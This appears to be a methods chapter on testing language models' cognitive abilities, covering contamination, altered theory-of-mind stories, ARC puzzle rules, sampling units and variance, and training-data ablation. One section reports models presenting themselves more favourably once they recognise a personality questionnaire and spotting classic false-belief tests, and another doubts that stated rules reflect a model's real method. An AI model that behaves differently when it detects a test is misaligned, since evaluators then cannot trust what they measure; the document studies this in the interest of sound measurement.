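The explanation that models do worse on grammar tests because they are asked a question is fairly well supported by this standard. Comparing log probabilities removes the question and usually improves the scores of smaller models, and word prediction shows a similar gap between asking models and measuring their probabilities. A separate check would be to ask the same models a trivial question in the same format, such as which of two numbered sentences contains the word "dog". One test supports the explanation for the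 failures on nested sentences, since a few examples restored success. The evidence that counting caused the failures on letter strings is still mixed.

Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out whether a model lacks an ability is to look inside it, which may also reveal one process interfering with another. But behavioural tests can already give convincing evidence that some failures reflect a missing ability. If a model can handle each of the task's demands separately, has seen examples of the format, has had varying amounts of room to reason and still fails several versions of the task, the best explanation is that it lacks the ability, at least for problems of that kind.

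A failure can matter to someone who wants to use a model even if it doesn't show that an ability is missing. A teacher choosing software to mark grammar exercises needs it to answer questions about sentences. If the software always gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" but tells half the class that the second is better, the teacher should choose something else.

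## When does a success show that the ability is there?

A model can also pass a test of an ability it lacks. The horse Clever Hans answered sums without doing arithmetic, and a language model has more ways to do this. It may have seen the question in training. It may rely on a feature of the question that the experimenter didn't intend to matter, or recognise the test and answer as people usually do. Ruling out each of these explanations requires a separate control condition.

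### Answers from the training data

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contains test items or very similar ones. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* distinguishes exact copies from *approximate retrieval*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term for working out an answer from similar questions and their answers. Through approximate retrieval, a model can answer a question it has never seen without having the general ability that the test is meant to measure.

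The best-known case is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it with a *false-belief task*. In one, a bag holds popcorn but its label reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The person being tested has to say what Sam thinks is in the bag. Someone who can't separate Sam's beliefs from their own knowledge will say popcorn.

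In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such stories to several language models and concluded that the best of them did about as well as nine-year-old children. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believed was inside, and 100% to "popcorn" as what Sam would find there.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed a few details of the same stories:

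| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | GPT-3.5's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Chocolate | Chocolate (99%) |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | Nothing in particular | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend, whom Sam believes, has said it holds popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |

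In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. Then both men come back. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket, but it also gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was there, though Mark had moved it.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine gets 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its score is 99%, but it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

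Kosinski argued that either models that pass these tests have theory of mind or psychologists need to rethink the tests. Ullman rejects this dilemma. A test can work well for people and still leave doubts about a machine, because the two are likely to use different methods. That position is reasonable, and researchers check for measurement invariance because of the same concern.

New stories are the usual defence against contamination. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski's later study used forty, written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. How much a new story rules out depends on what is new about it. Here is how three methods would do on the popcorn task:

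| Version | Recalls the exact story | Assumes that people believe labels | Works out what Sam knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Right | Right | Right |
| New names and objects | Guesses | Right | Right |
| Label no longer matters | Probably wrong | Wrong | Right |

Only the last version separates someone who understands Sam's situation from someone who has learned how these stories usually go.

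Failing an altered story isn't conclusive either, because the alteration can add auxiliary demands. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent-bag story one step at a time and found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That gap in knowledge is about containers rather than beliefs, and it can't explain why GPT-3.5 answered as if Sam would be fooled by a label in Sam's own handwriting, or as if Mark had forgotten moving the cat.

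### What later models do with the altered stories

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so they may now be in the training data themselves. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new ones on the same principles. They gave half marks for answers that were nearly right or that the model corrected when questioned. These are the average scores, with two of the seven alterations shown separately:

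| Model | Five alterations | Two alterations with the moved object in plain view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0.70 | 0.00 |

These models pass with most of the changes that made GPT-3.5 fail, and reasoning helped Claude. De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer but have not acquired a new kind of social reasoning.

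The zeros are harder to interpret. In one of the failed stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers say the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room, where Adu would see the flower immediately. But in Claude's summary of the story, Adu simply comes home, and a person might also say that Adu would go to the chest. Human answers to these stories would help show whether the failures come from the models or the stories.

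A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the information given to the model while keeping the character's belief the same. A woman puts an object in a blue container and leaves. In one version of the prompt, someone then moves it to another, unspecified container. In the other, someone moves it to a particular one, such as the red container. The woman doesn't know about the move in either version. The model gives the probability that she will look first in each of four containers. If it gives the red container a higher probability when the prompt places the object there, the added information is affecting its judgment of what she knows.

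### From stories to games

A story only asks for a comment on someone else's beliefs. In a game, a player has to use them. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested 251 people and 2,099 runs of four models on two games. (Mentalization is another name for using theory of mind to guide your own choices.)

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working if the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. The subject played the employee for 150 rounds against a program playing the employer, which tracked the employee's choices and allowed for how its own choices would affect the employee's expectations. Some models also played a second condition where they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

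| Player | Rounds spent working | Average payoff (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 34% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 0.50 |

GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people, and neither did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. The researchers renamed the options J, Q and Z because models are known to favour some of the usual names. People and DeepSeek did worse against more sophisticated opponents, while GPT-5 did better against them. Overall, GPT-5 earned more than people.

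Memorised stories can't explain this, since the best move depends on how the opponent has just been playing. But a good payoff doesn't always come from good predictions. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned over 50% more in the inspection game when it had to predict its opponent's move first, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. It may have gained just by becoming less repetitive, because players who switched more often tended to earn more.

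Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of decision-making to the choices to find the method behind them. In the inspection game, the same model fitted both people and GPT-5 best. It assumes that the player considers how their own moves influence the opponent. But when the researchers used this model to simulate GPT-5, the simulation switched in 43% of rounds, while the real GPT-5 switched in 53%. The model is therefore an incomplete description of how GPT-5 plays, even if it is better than the alternatives they tried.

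The language models also had an advantage over people in the comparison, because their prompt included the last ten rounds and they had no time limit. People had to remember those rounds and choose within three or four seconds. The study is good evidence that GPT-5, a 2025 model, can adapt to an opponent that adapts to it, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5 is better than people at understanding other minds.

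### Answers from an unintended feature

A new test item can still have a flaw that lets a model get it right for the wrong reason. The clearest examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure a humanlike form of general intelligence. Each puzzle gives a few demonstrations of a rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

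ConceptARC is a simpler set of 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". GPT-4 solved 25% of them in an early test (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*). Reasoning models do far better, at least when they get the grids as text, with each colour written as a number from 0 to 9.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three reasoning models for the rule as well as the grid. They compared these rules with ones that people had written in an earlier study, and sorted them into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and those that didn't fit. (The study has since been revised, and Mitchell, one of its authors, lists it as due to appear at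 the NeurIPS conference in 2026.)

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

The last four columns cover only puzzles with a correct grid. In one of them, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appeared least often and return the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer, but the code numbers were only meant to label the colours.

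Mitchell has said that about 70% of the models' rules were the intended ones, compared with about 90% of people's. The figure for people is 91% if you leave out the rules that nobody could classify, and 74% if you count those as failures. The gap between people and o3 could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. People also saw colours instead of numbers, so they couldn't have used Claude's rule. Although none of this makes Claude's rule any better, it is good reason not to make much of the comparison with people.

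To test whether a model relies on an unintended feature, researchers can change that feature and leave everything else alone. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its accuracy, averaged over two runs, fell from 79% to 65%, and on a harder set from 23% to 15%. They suggest that the model has become too used to the numbers through training on ARC puzzles.

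That is plausible, but they tried only one set of symbols, and a tokenizer may treat rows of punctuation differently from rows of digits. A better test would keep the digits and shuffle which colour each one stands for. The tokens would be the same kind, but any rule that relied on the order of the numbers would stop working.

Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When the models received the puzzles as images, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of them but the correct grid for only 29%. For Gemini, the figures were 24% and 6%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, an error unrelated to abstract reasoning.

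### Do stated rules reveal the method?

All of this assumes that the rule a model writes down is the rule it used. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid that came with it in 92–98% of cases, including cases where the grid was wrong. Mitchell takes this as evidence that the rules faithfully describe how the models produced the grids.

The check shows that the rule and the grid are consistent, which is weaker than showing that the model used the rule to produce the grid. A model could find the grid some other way and then come up with a rule that describes it. The prompt asked for the rule before the grid, so the rule could have influenced the grid, but these models do much of their reasoning before they write either.

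Stated rules also vary from one run to the next. When the researchers gave each model a sample of puzzles three times, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54–56% of cases. A rule may describe one attempt well but not how the model usually solves the puzzle.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether models can use a rule in several ways. For each of 400 ARC puzzles, five models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the standard format but passed all five additional tests on only 21–58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1–8%.

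Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with an 85% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests will pass all five only 44% of the time. Results also vary by chance between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. To allow for this, Beger, Yi and Mitchell compared two ways of using five more attempts on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had fully passed. Five different tests exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, and five attempts at a single test did so 20.2% of the time. Testing a rule in different ways therefore helps, but repetition alone would have exposed most of the failures.

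They also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test on the same puzzle, its program matched the wrong answer only 21% of the time. A low figure is partly expected, since a correct program shouldn't match a wrong answer, but it does show that most of those errors didn't come from following a mistaken rule. However, each test took place in a fresh conversation, where the model couldn't see its program and may have worked out a different rule.

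A stronger check is to use the stated rule to predict what the model will do next. Suppose the demonstrations include the row 2 5 8, with 5 as the answer. "Take the middle one" and "take the second smallest" both fit. In the row 5 2 8, the first rule gives 2 and the second gives 5. If a model's stated rule is the second one and it then picks the second smallest number in a series of rows like this, it probably does work that way. If it picks the middle number instead, the stated rule was a poor description of its method, and the model was better at the puzzle than its explanation suggested.

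### Answers to a recognised test

People who know they are taking a personality test often try to look good, which psychologists call *socially desirable responding*. In 2024, *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys*, by Salecha and colleagues, reported the same tendency in language models. The researchers varied how many questionnaire items a model saw at once. When models saw more items, which made it easier to tell what the questionnaire was for, they described themselves more favorably, for example as more extraverted and less neurotic. GPT-4's scores moved by as much as 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile.

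Reverse-scored items reduced the shift but didn't remove it, so a preference for high numbers doesn't fully explain it. To test whether recognizing the test causes the shift, an experimenter could show a single item and state that it comes from a personality test, or surround the item with unrelated questions. A shift in the first case would suggest that recognition matters, and a shift in the second that the number of questions does.

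A model can pass a test of ability by recognizing the test. De Haan and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test. A model that knows this can answer "where the character left it" without thinking about the character. Claude made the same remark about Adu's flower, but there the researchers counted the standard answer as wrong. De Haan and colleagues doubt that recognition explains the models' success in general, because the models also did well on other kinds of theory-of-mind task. That seems right, although some of those tasks are well known too.

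These remarks can't measure how often models recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. A researcher could ask the model in a separate conversation whether each item looks like part of a test, then compare its results on the items it identifies with its results on the rest. Asking in the same conversation might make the model suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't have.

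The main remedy is to use items that look like ordinary requests, such as the reference letters in Jung and colleagues' study of sexism. But writing a letter involves many things besides attitudes to women, and a letter is harder to score than a number from 1 to 5. It therefore makes sense to give the same model both ordinary requests and rating-scale items.

### When an unfamiliar method is still an ability

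Researchers who look hard for tricks can make the opposite mistake of assuming that if a model does as well as people but in a different way, its method can't be general. Millière and Rathkopf call this *mechanistic chauvinism*.

They use addition as an example. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums wouldn't be able to add, because it would fail on any sum that wasn't in the table. A model that had learned a general procedure would be able to add, even if no person adds that way. A pocket calculator converts numbers to binary, which is nothing like what children learn at school, but nobody thinks this makes its answers a trick.

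People also memorise the sums of single digits and combine them by carrying, so memorising isn't a problem in itself. The range of sums the method can handle matters, and an experimenter can test it. A large model might be able to store every sum of two numbers below 1,000, which takes a table of a million entries. But there are about 80 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to store, so a model that gets a random sample of them right without a calculator must be computing the answers somehow.

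A model's errors also help show whether it relies on a table or follows a procedure. If it relies on a table, it should do well on sums that are common in its training data and badly on rare ones of the same length. If it follows a procedure, its mistakes should depend on the steps, for example by being more frequent when a sum involves a lot of carrying.

By this standard, some of the unintended rules in the ConceptARC study are worse than others. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its area. This rule fails when the bottom shape is mostly uncovered. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta square next to an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Being able to reach the edge without crossing a wall is a good definition of being outside, though Beger and colleagues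 treat the rule as a substitute for the real concept. The rule would still leave the middle of a thick magenta shape in place. Researchers could find this flaw by testing larger shapes, but not by objecting that people don't think this way.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, but not that an ability must work as it does in people. If the definition of addition included how a brain does it, no experiment could show that a computer can add. They are replying to the objection that people are the right standard because human thought is the only clear example of thought in language and models learn from human writing.

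The objection has more force against the claim that a high ARC score demonstrates *humanlike* reasoning, because that claim is about method, and unhumanlike rules count against it. A model's method also affects how much a short test can establish. *PotARCin* builds on an argument by Mancoridis and colleagues that a few questions are enough to test a person's grasp of a concept only because people misunderstand concepts in familiar ways. A model may misunderstand them in ways the questions weren't designed to catch, so it should be tested on a wider range of questions than a person, even if its method turns out to be sound.

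A model may also have both a table of memorised answers and a general procedure. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that learned a general method for a kind of addition but kept making errors for a while because memorised answers interfered with the method. Researchers discovered this by looking inside the networks. Judged by its answers alone, such a network could look just like the machine in Ullman's example that fails on 213 × 261, so even a striking failure doesn't prove that a model has only memorised its answers.

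## What counts as one test subject, and how many are needed?

When 1,000 people guess the number of sweets in a jar, some guess too high and others too low, so their average is often close to the truth. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a 2023 study in which simulated participants didn't show this effect. They all relied on what one model knew, so their errors didn't cancel out.

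A researcher who asks one model 1,000 times whether it is talkative has a similar problem. If each answer comes from a new conversation, the answers are good evidence of how that model responds to that prompt. But the review warns against analysing them as answers from 1,000 participants, because another 1,000 would reveal nothing about a different wording or a different model. Statisticians call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. Answers from a single conversation are even less independent, because the model reads its earlier answers before giving the next.

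### Choosing the unit

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes three easily confused units. The unit of observation is a single answer. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. A volunteer who reads 40 sentences provides 40 observations but is still one test subject. If a researcher runs each model 20 times and compares the models' averages, the unit of analysis is the model, however many runs there are.

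The right unit depends on the claim:

| Unit | What the researcher samples | A claim it can support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A conversation | Fresh conversations with one model | This model usually answers 4 to this prompt |
| A model with a persona | Personas given to one model | This model gives higher ratings when it plays outgoing characters |
| A model | Several models, each with one average score | Among these models, the larger ones give higher ratings |
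| A family of models | Developers, or the base models they build on | Language models in general give high ratings |

Researchers often assign personas to get varied answers, but 100 personas given to one model still sample only one model. Jung and colleagues add that the results may depend on which personas the researcher picked. The results can also change with the model. In *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), Lin describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played adults from the United States and South Korea. GPT-4 reproduced known personality differences between the two countries, but GPT-3.5 didn't.

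Jung and colleagues treated each of their 17 models as one individual and ran each test five times. They left out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis because both need a proper sample of individuals, and nobody knows how to construct one from language models. They also cite a 2024 paper on the requirements for giving human tests to models, in which Löhn and colleagues question whether the tests' assumptions still hold and ask whether a model is an individual or a population.

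Sühr and colleagues list defining a test subject and choosing a sample among the field's open problems. It's unclear what population a sample of language models should represent. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were built on the same few pre-trained models, and some specialized in tasks such as writing code. Sühr and colleagues suggest that models may change too quickly to define a population, in which case researchers will need methods that don't require one.

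Some studies can proceed before researchers settle what counts as one test subject. A claim about one named model requires a good range of prompts but not a population of models. The problem is much more serious for a claim that a questionnaire measures a trait on which models differ, because that claim depends on how scores vary across models.

### More prompts or more answers?

Suppose a researcher writes P paraphrases of "I am talkative" and collects S ratings for each, all in fresh conversations. The variance of the average rating is:

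variance = (variance between prompts) / P + (variance within prompts) / (P × S)

Each paraphrase shifts the ratings up or down every time the model answers it, so only more paraphrases can average this out. The second term comes from the random choice of tokens, and every answer helps to reduce it. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the average is likely to be from the average with unlimited paraphrases and answers.

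Suppose the variance is 0.01 between prompts and 0.25 within them. On a 1-to-5 scale, these are standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 points. For one prompt sampled 1,000 times, the standard error is:

√(0.01/1 + 0.25/1,000) = √0.01025 ≈ 0.10

For ten prompts sampled 100 times each, it is:

√(0.01/10 + 0.25/1,000) = √0.00125 ≈ 0.035

Both designs use 1,000 answers, but the second is almost three times as precise. With 1,000 paraphrases answered once each, the standard error would be 0.016.

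A researcher who treated 1,000 answers to one prompt as independent would also report 0.016, but the correct figure is more than six times larger. The researcher couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because one paraphrase isn't enough to estimate how much paraphrases differ.

Survey statisticians express the same problem as a *design effect*, which *GYROval* applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

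Here n is the number of answers in each group, and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the example, ρ is 0.01/0.26, or about 0.04. The design effect for 1,000 answers to one prompt is about 39, so they give about as much information as one answer to each of 25 different prompts. Ten prompts with 100 answers each give about as much information as one answer to each of 208 prompts.

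This affects the decision about when to stop collecting answers. Lin suggests that researchers could repeat a test until the 95% confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the average on a five-point scale. A researcher who used one prompt and considered only the variation between answers would stop after about 24 answers, but the real margin, allowing for other wordings, would be 0.28 points. The rule works well for describing answers to one fixed prompt, but a claim about talkativeness needs several prompts.

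### Items, models and judges

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula with benchmark questions in place of prompts. If answers are scored right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, collecting a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third. Collecting four answers reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires new questions.

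The same reasoning applies to any other source of variation. The uncertainty caused by differences between items shrinks only when more items are tested, and the same is true for models. Ten paraphrases of "I am talkative" are still one extraversion item. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have made the sample look more than 100 times larger.

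*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the formula to prompts, items, models and LLM judges together. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3%. For the same budget, asking each question three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding new questions first and then new prompts.

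On a safety benchmark where LLM judges scored the replies, by contrast, disagreement among three judges accounted for 73% of the variance. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating every judgment eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of the variance in a creativity test came from the model, the prompt, and repeated answers to the same prompt. The researchers asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and collecting 100 answers to each. The model accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, the prompt for 36%, and repeated answers for 11%. For the number of ideas,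 the model accounted for 51%, the prompt for 4%, and repeated answers for 34%.

The 36% probably overstates the effect of wording, because some of the prompts assigned a creative persona or included an example. Its confidence interval, from 35.8% to 37.1%, is surprisingly narrow for a study with ten prompts. Haase and colleagues calculated it by resampling answers within each combination of model and prompt, so it applies only to those models and prompts, and ten other prompts could have produced a very different share.

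Since the shares vary so much from task to task, Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies everything at once. The researcher can then spend the main budget on whatever causes the most variation.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation between answers, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model's chance of getting a true/false question right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, but at temperature 1 the researcher can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the answers.

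Low variation also makes effects look large. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) repeated 14 psychology studies with model-generated samples. At low temperatures the answers hardly varied, and the effect sizes came out too high. Psychologists often calculate an effect size by dividing the difference between two conditions by the standard deviation of the answers. If a change in the prompt moves ratings by 0.1 points and the standard deviation is 1 point, the effect size is 0.1, which is tiny. If the standard deviation is 0.1 points, the same change has an effect size of 1, which psychologists would call large.

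### Related models

Testing more models helps less if they are closely related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or base architecture.

Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages may have simply inherited a feature they share. *Computational Typology* (2025) deals with this by estimating one component for each language family and another for each language. A researcher could likewise estimate one component for each developer and another for each model.

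Suppose a study tests 20 models, five from each of four developers, and 60% of the variance in scores lies between developers. The design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, so the 20 models provide about as much information as six unrelated ones.

*Clustered standard errors* account for the similarity between models in the same family. The calculation starts with the usual variance and adds a term for every pair of models in the same family. The term is positive if both models score above average or both score below it, so the standard error grows when models in a family score alike. Miller used the method for questions that share a reading passage, and on one benchmark the standard error was three times as large as it was without clustering.

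Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time will give them 8–12% of the time. Lin recommends using corrected methods with fewer than about 20 clusters and only describing the results with fewer than about five. If each developer counts as one cluster, the study of 20 models has four, so it can support only weak claims about language models in general.

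Even with so few families, a researcher can repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time. If larger models seem more agreeable but the pattern disappears without one developer's models, the finding is about that developer, not about size. Messing ran this kind of check on the safety benchmark's judges. The judges accounted for between 68% and 83% of the variance whichever judge was left out, so no single judge was responsible for the result.

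Leaving out one model family can't reveal a weakness that every family shares. Shared weaknesses are a real concern because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models had more errors in common. The best models may therefore be growing less useful as independent subjects.

### The same subject in every condition

Researchers who study animals have long had to work with few subjects. Rane and colleagues give the example of Pavlov's dogs, which heard a tone before they were fed and later salivated at the tone alone. The dogs may have learned to associate the tone with food, or repeated feeding may have made them salivate more.

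An experimenter could compare them with a dog that received only food, but that dog might naturally salivate less or learn more slowly. A *within-subject* design avoids this problem. Each dog hears two tones, one followed by food and one not, and the experimenter compares its responses to the two tones. Because each dog is its own control, such experiments can sometimes show a strong effect with only two subjects.

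The same design works for language models, and the analysis should use it too. Miller recommends subtracting one score from the other on each question before averaging, because a question that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other. If the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the scores were treated as unrelated. Two models from different developers could be enough to show that an effect isn't peculiar to one of them, but not to show how common it is.

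Models also have an advantage over dogs as test subjects, because a model in a fresh conversation has no memory of the previous condition. A dog that has learned to expect food after one tone will remember it when it hears the next, so experimenters have to vary the order of the tones and hope that the effects balance out. Tests for models can also be far longer than tests for people, as Sühr and colleagues point out.

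This works only if the conversation is fresh. Lin advises using a developer's programming interface, because the chat website may have a memory feature or custom instructions that carry over. Researchers should also check that their own software isn't returning a stored reply when a prompt is repeated.

A less obvious drawback of fresh conversations is that the model may not be able to tell what the researcher is varying. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a study in which a model predicted whether a shopper would buy a product at various prices. The predicted chance of buying at first rose with the price, apparently because the model treated a higher price as a sign that competitors' prices and other circumstances had changed too. A person who saw all the prices in turn would probably realise that only the price was changing, but a model given one price per conversation can't make that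 comparison. Explaining the experiment in the prompt produced more plausible answers, but it also changed the task, because real shoppers don't know that a researcher is varying the price.

### When the subject changes or disappears

A model's name may refer to a different model a month later. Lin cites large changes in GPT-4's performance on several tasks between its March and June 2023 versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores, however, stayed stable for about four months across two versions, according to *From Prompts to Constructs*. A researcher can't know whether an update has changed a model's behavior without testing again, which is impossible once the company has retired the old version.

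A model update between conditions can also look like an effect of the experiment. Mixing the conditions in random order prevents this. Repeating a few fixed prompts at the start and end of the experiment can reveal a large change in the model, even when the version name stays the same.

Exact replication requires the same model, so an open model whose weights the researcher has saved is the safest choice. Repeating the experiment on a newer model tests whether the result generalises. If the newer model gives a different result, the original finding may have been wrong or the models may differ, and without the old model it may be impossible to tell which.

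Other researchers can at least check the analysis if the report includes enough detail. Most of these items come from Lin's recommendations:

- the developer, the exact version of the model, its training cutoff if known, and whether the researcher used the website or the programming interface
- the date and time of every answer
- the temperature and other sampling settings, the limit on reply length and any reasoning setting
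- every prompt exactly as sent, including hidden instructions and earlier turns of the conversation
- the complete replies, including refusals, and the code that turned them into scores
- the number of families, models, items, paraphrases and conversations, and which of these is the unit of analysis
- the rule for when to stop collecting answers, and any departures from the original plan
- the prompts, settings and models that the researcher tried and then dropped

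The last item matters because a researcher can try dozens of prompts and temperatures in an afternoon, and some may give a statistically significant result by chance.

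## What can be done to a language model that cannot be done to a person or an animal?

Language models allow experiments that would be impossible or cruel with people and animals. Researchers can decide everything a model reads before a test, train a known trait into it, or change its internal state while it answers.

### Removing a phrase from the training text

Biologists sometimes use *controlled rearing*, which means raising an animal without a particular experience to find out whether it needs that experience to develop an ability. Songbirds that never hear an adult of their species, for example, often grow up to sing abnormally. Researchers who can't control an animal's upbringing still have to take it into account. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that interpreting an animal's test result requires considering its evolutionary history, development and previous training.

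Researchers can train a language model on a collection of text, then train another on the same collection with something removed. An exact equivalent is impossible with a bird, because it would mean raising the same bird twice, once hearing song and once not.

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studies phrases such as "a beautiful five days". English speakers accept these phrases even though "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun and the number normally comes before the adjective. The paper tests whether a model has to memorise examples of such phrases or can work them out from more common ones.

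Their full training text had about 100 million words, a realistic amount for a person to encounter. It contained 2,448 phrases of this kind, in about 0.02% of its sentences. They trained some small transformers on the full text and others on a version of the same length that replaced those sentences with other ones.

They then tested the models on 2,027 new examples. For each one, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four faulty versions, which for this phrase would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score for each version was:

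score = (1/n) × log [P(phrase | preceding words) / P₀(phrase)]

Here n is the length of the phrase, P is the model's probability for it, and P₀ is the probability you would expect from how common each word is. Dividing by P₀ matters because removing sentences from the training text also makes their words rarer.

Models trained on the full text got about 70% right, and those that had never seen such a phrase got 47%. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so if the five phrases were scored at random, the correct one would come first 20% of the time. The 47% is well above either figure.

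The models may have learned from similar phrases, so the researchers removed some of those too. The largest losses came from three changes:

- removing phrases such as "a few days"
- removing sentences that treat a plural amount as singular, such as "Five miles is a long way to go"
- removing text until adjectives and numbers followed "a" or "an" equally often

Removing a large amount of unrelated text did much less harm. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look like the most obvious source.

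A final check by hand showed that the search for phrases to remove had found 17 of 18. To test whether a few missed phrases could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald added 300 scrambled phrases, such as "five beautiful a days", to the training text. The models hardly improved on the scrambled order, so a few missed phrases probably don't explain the result.

This is much better evidence against memorisation than a test with new wording, because the researchers knew what was in the models' training data. *TokSuite* also trained new models from scratch, to compare tokenizers. Such training is affordable for small models but far too expensive for the largest ones.

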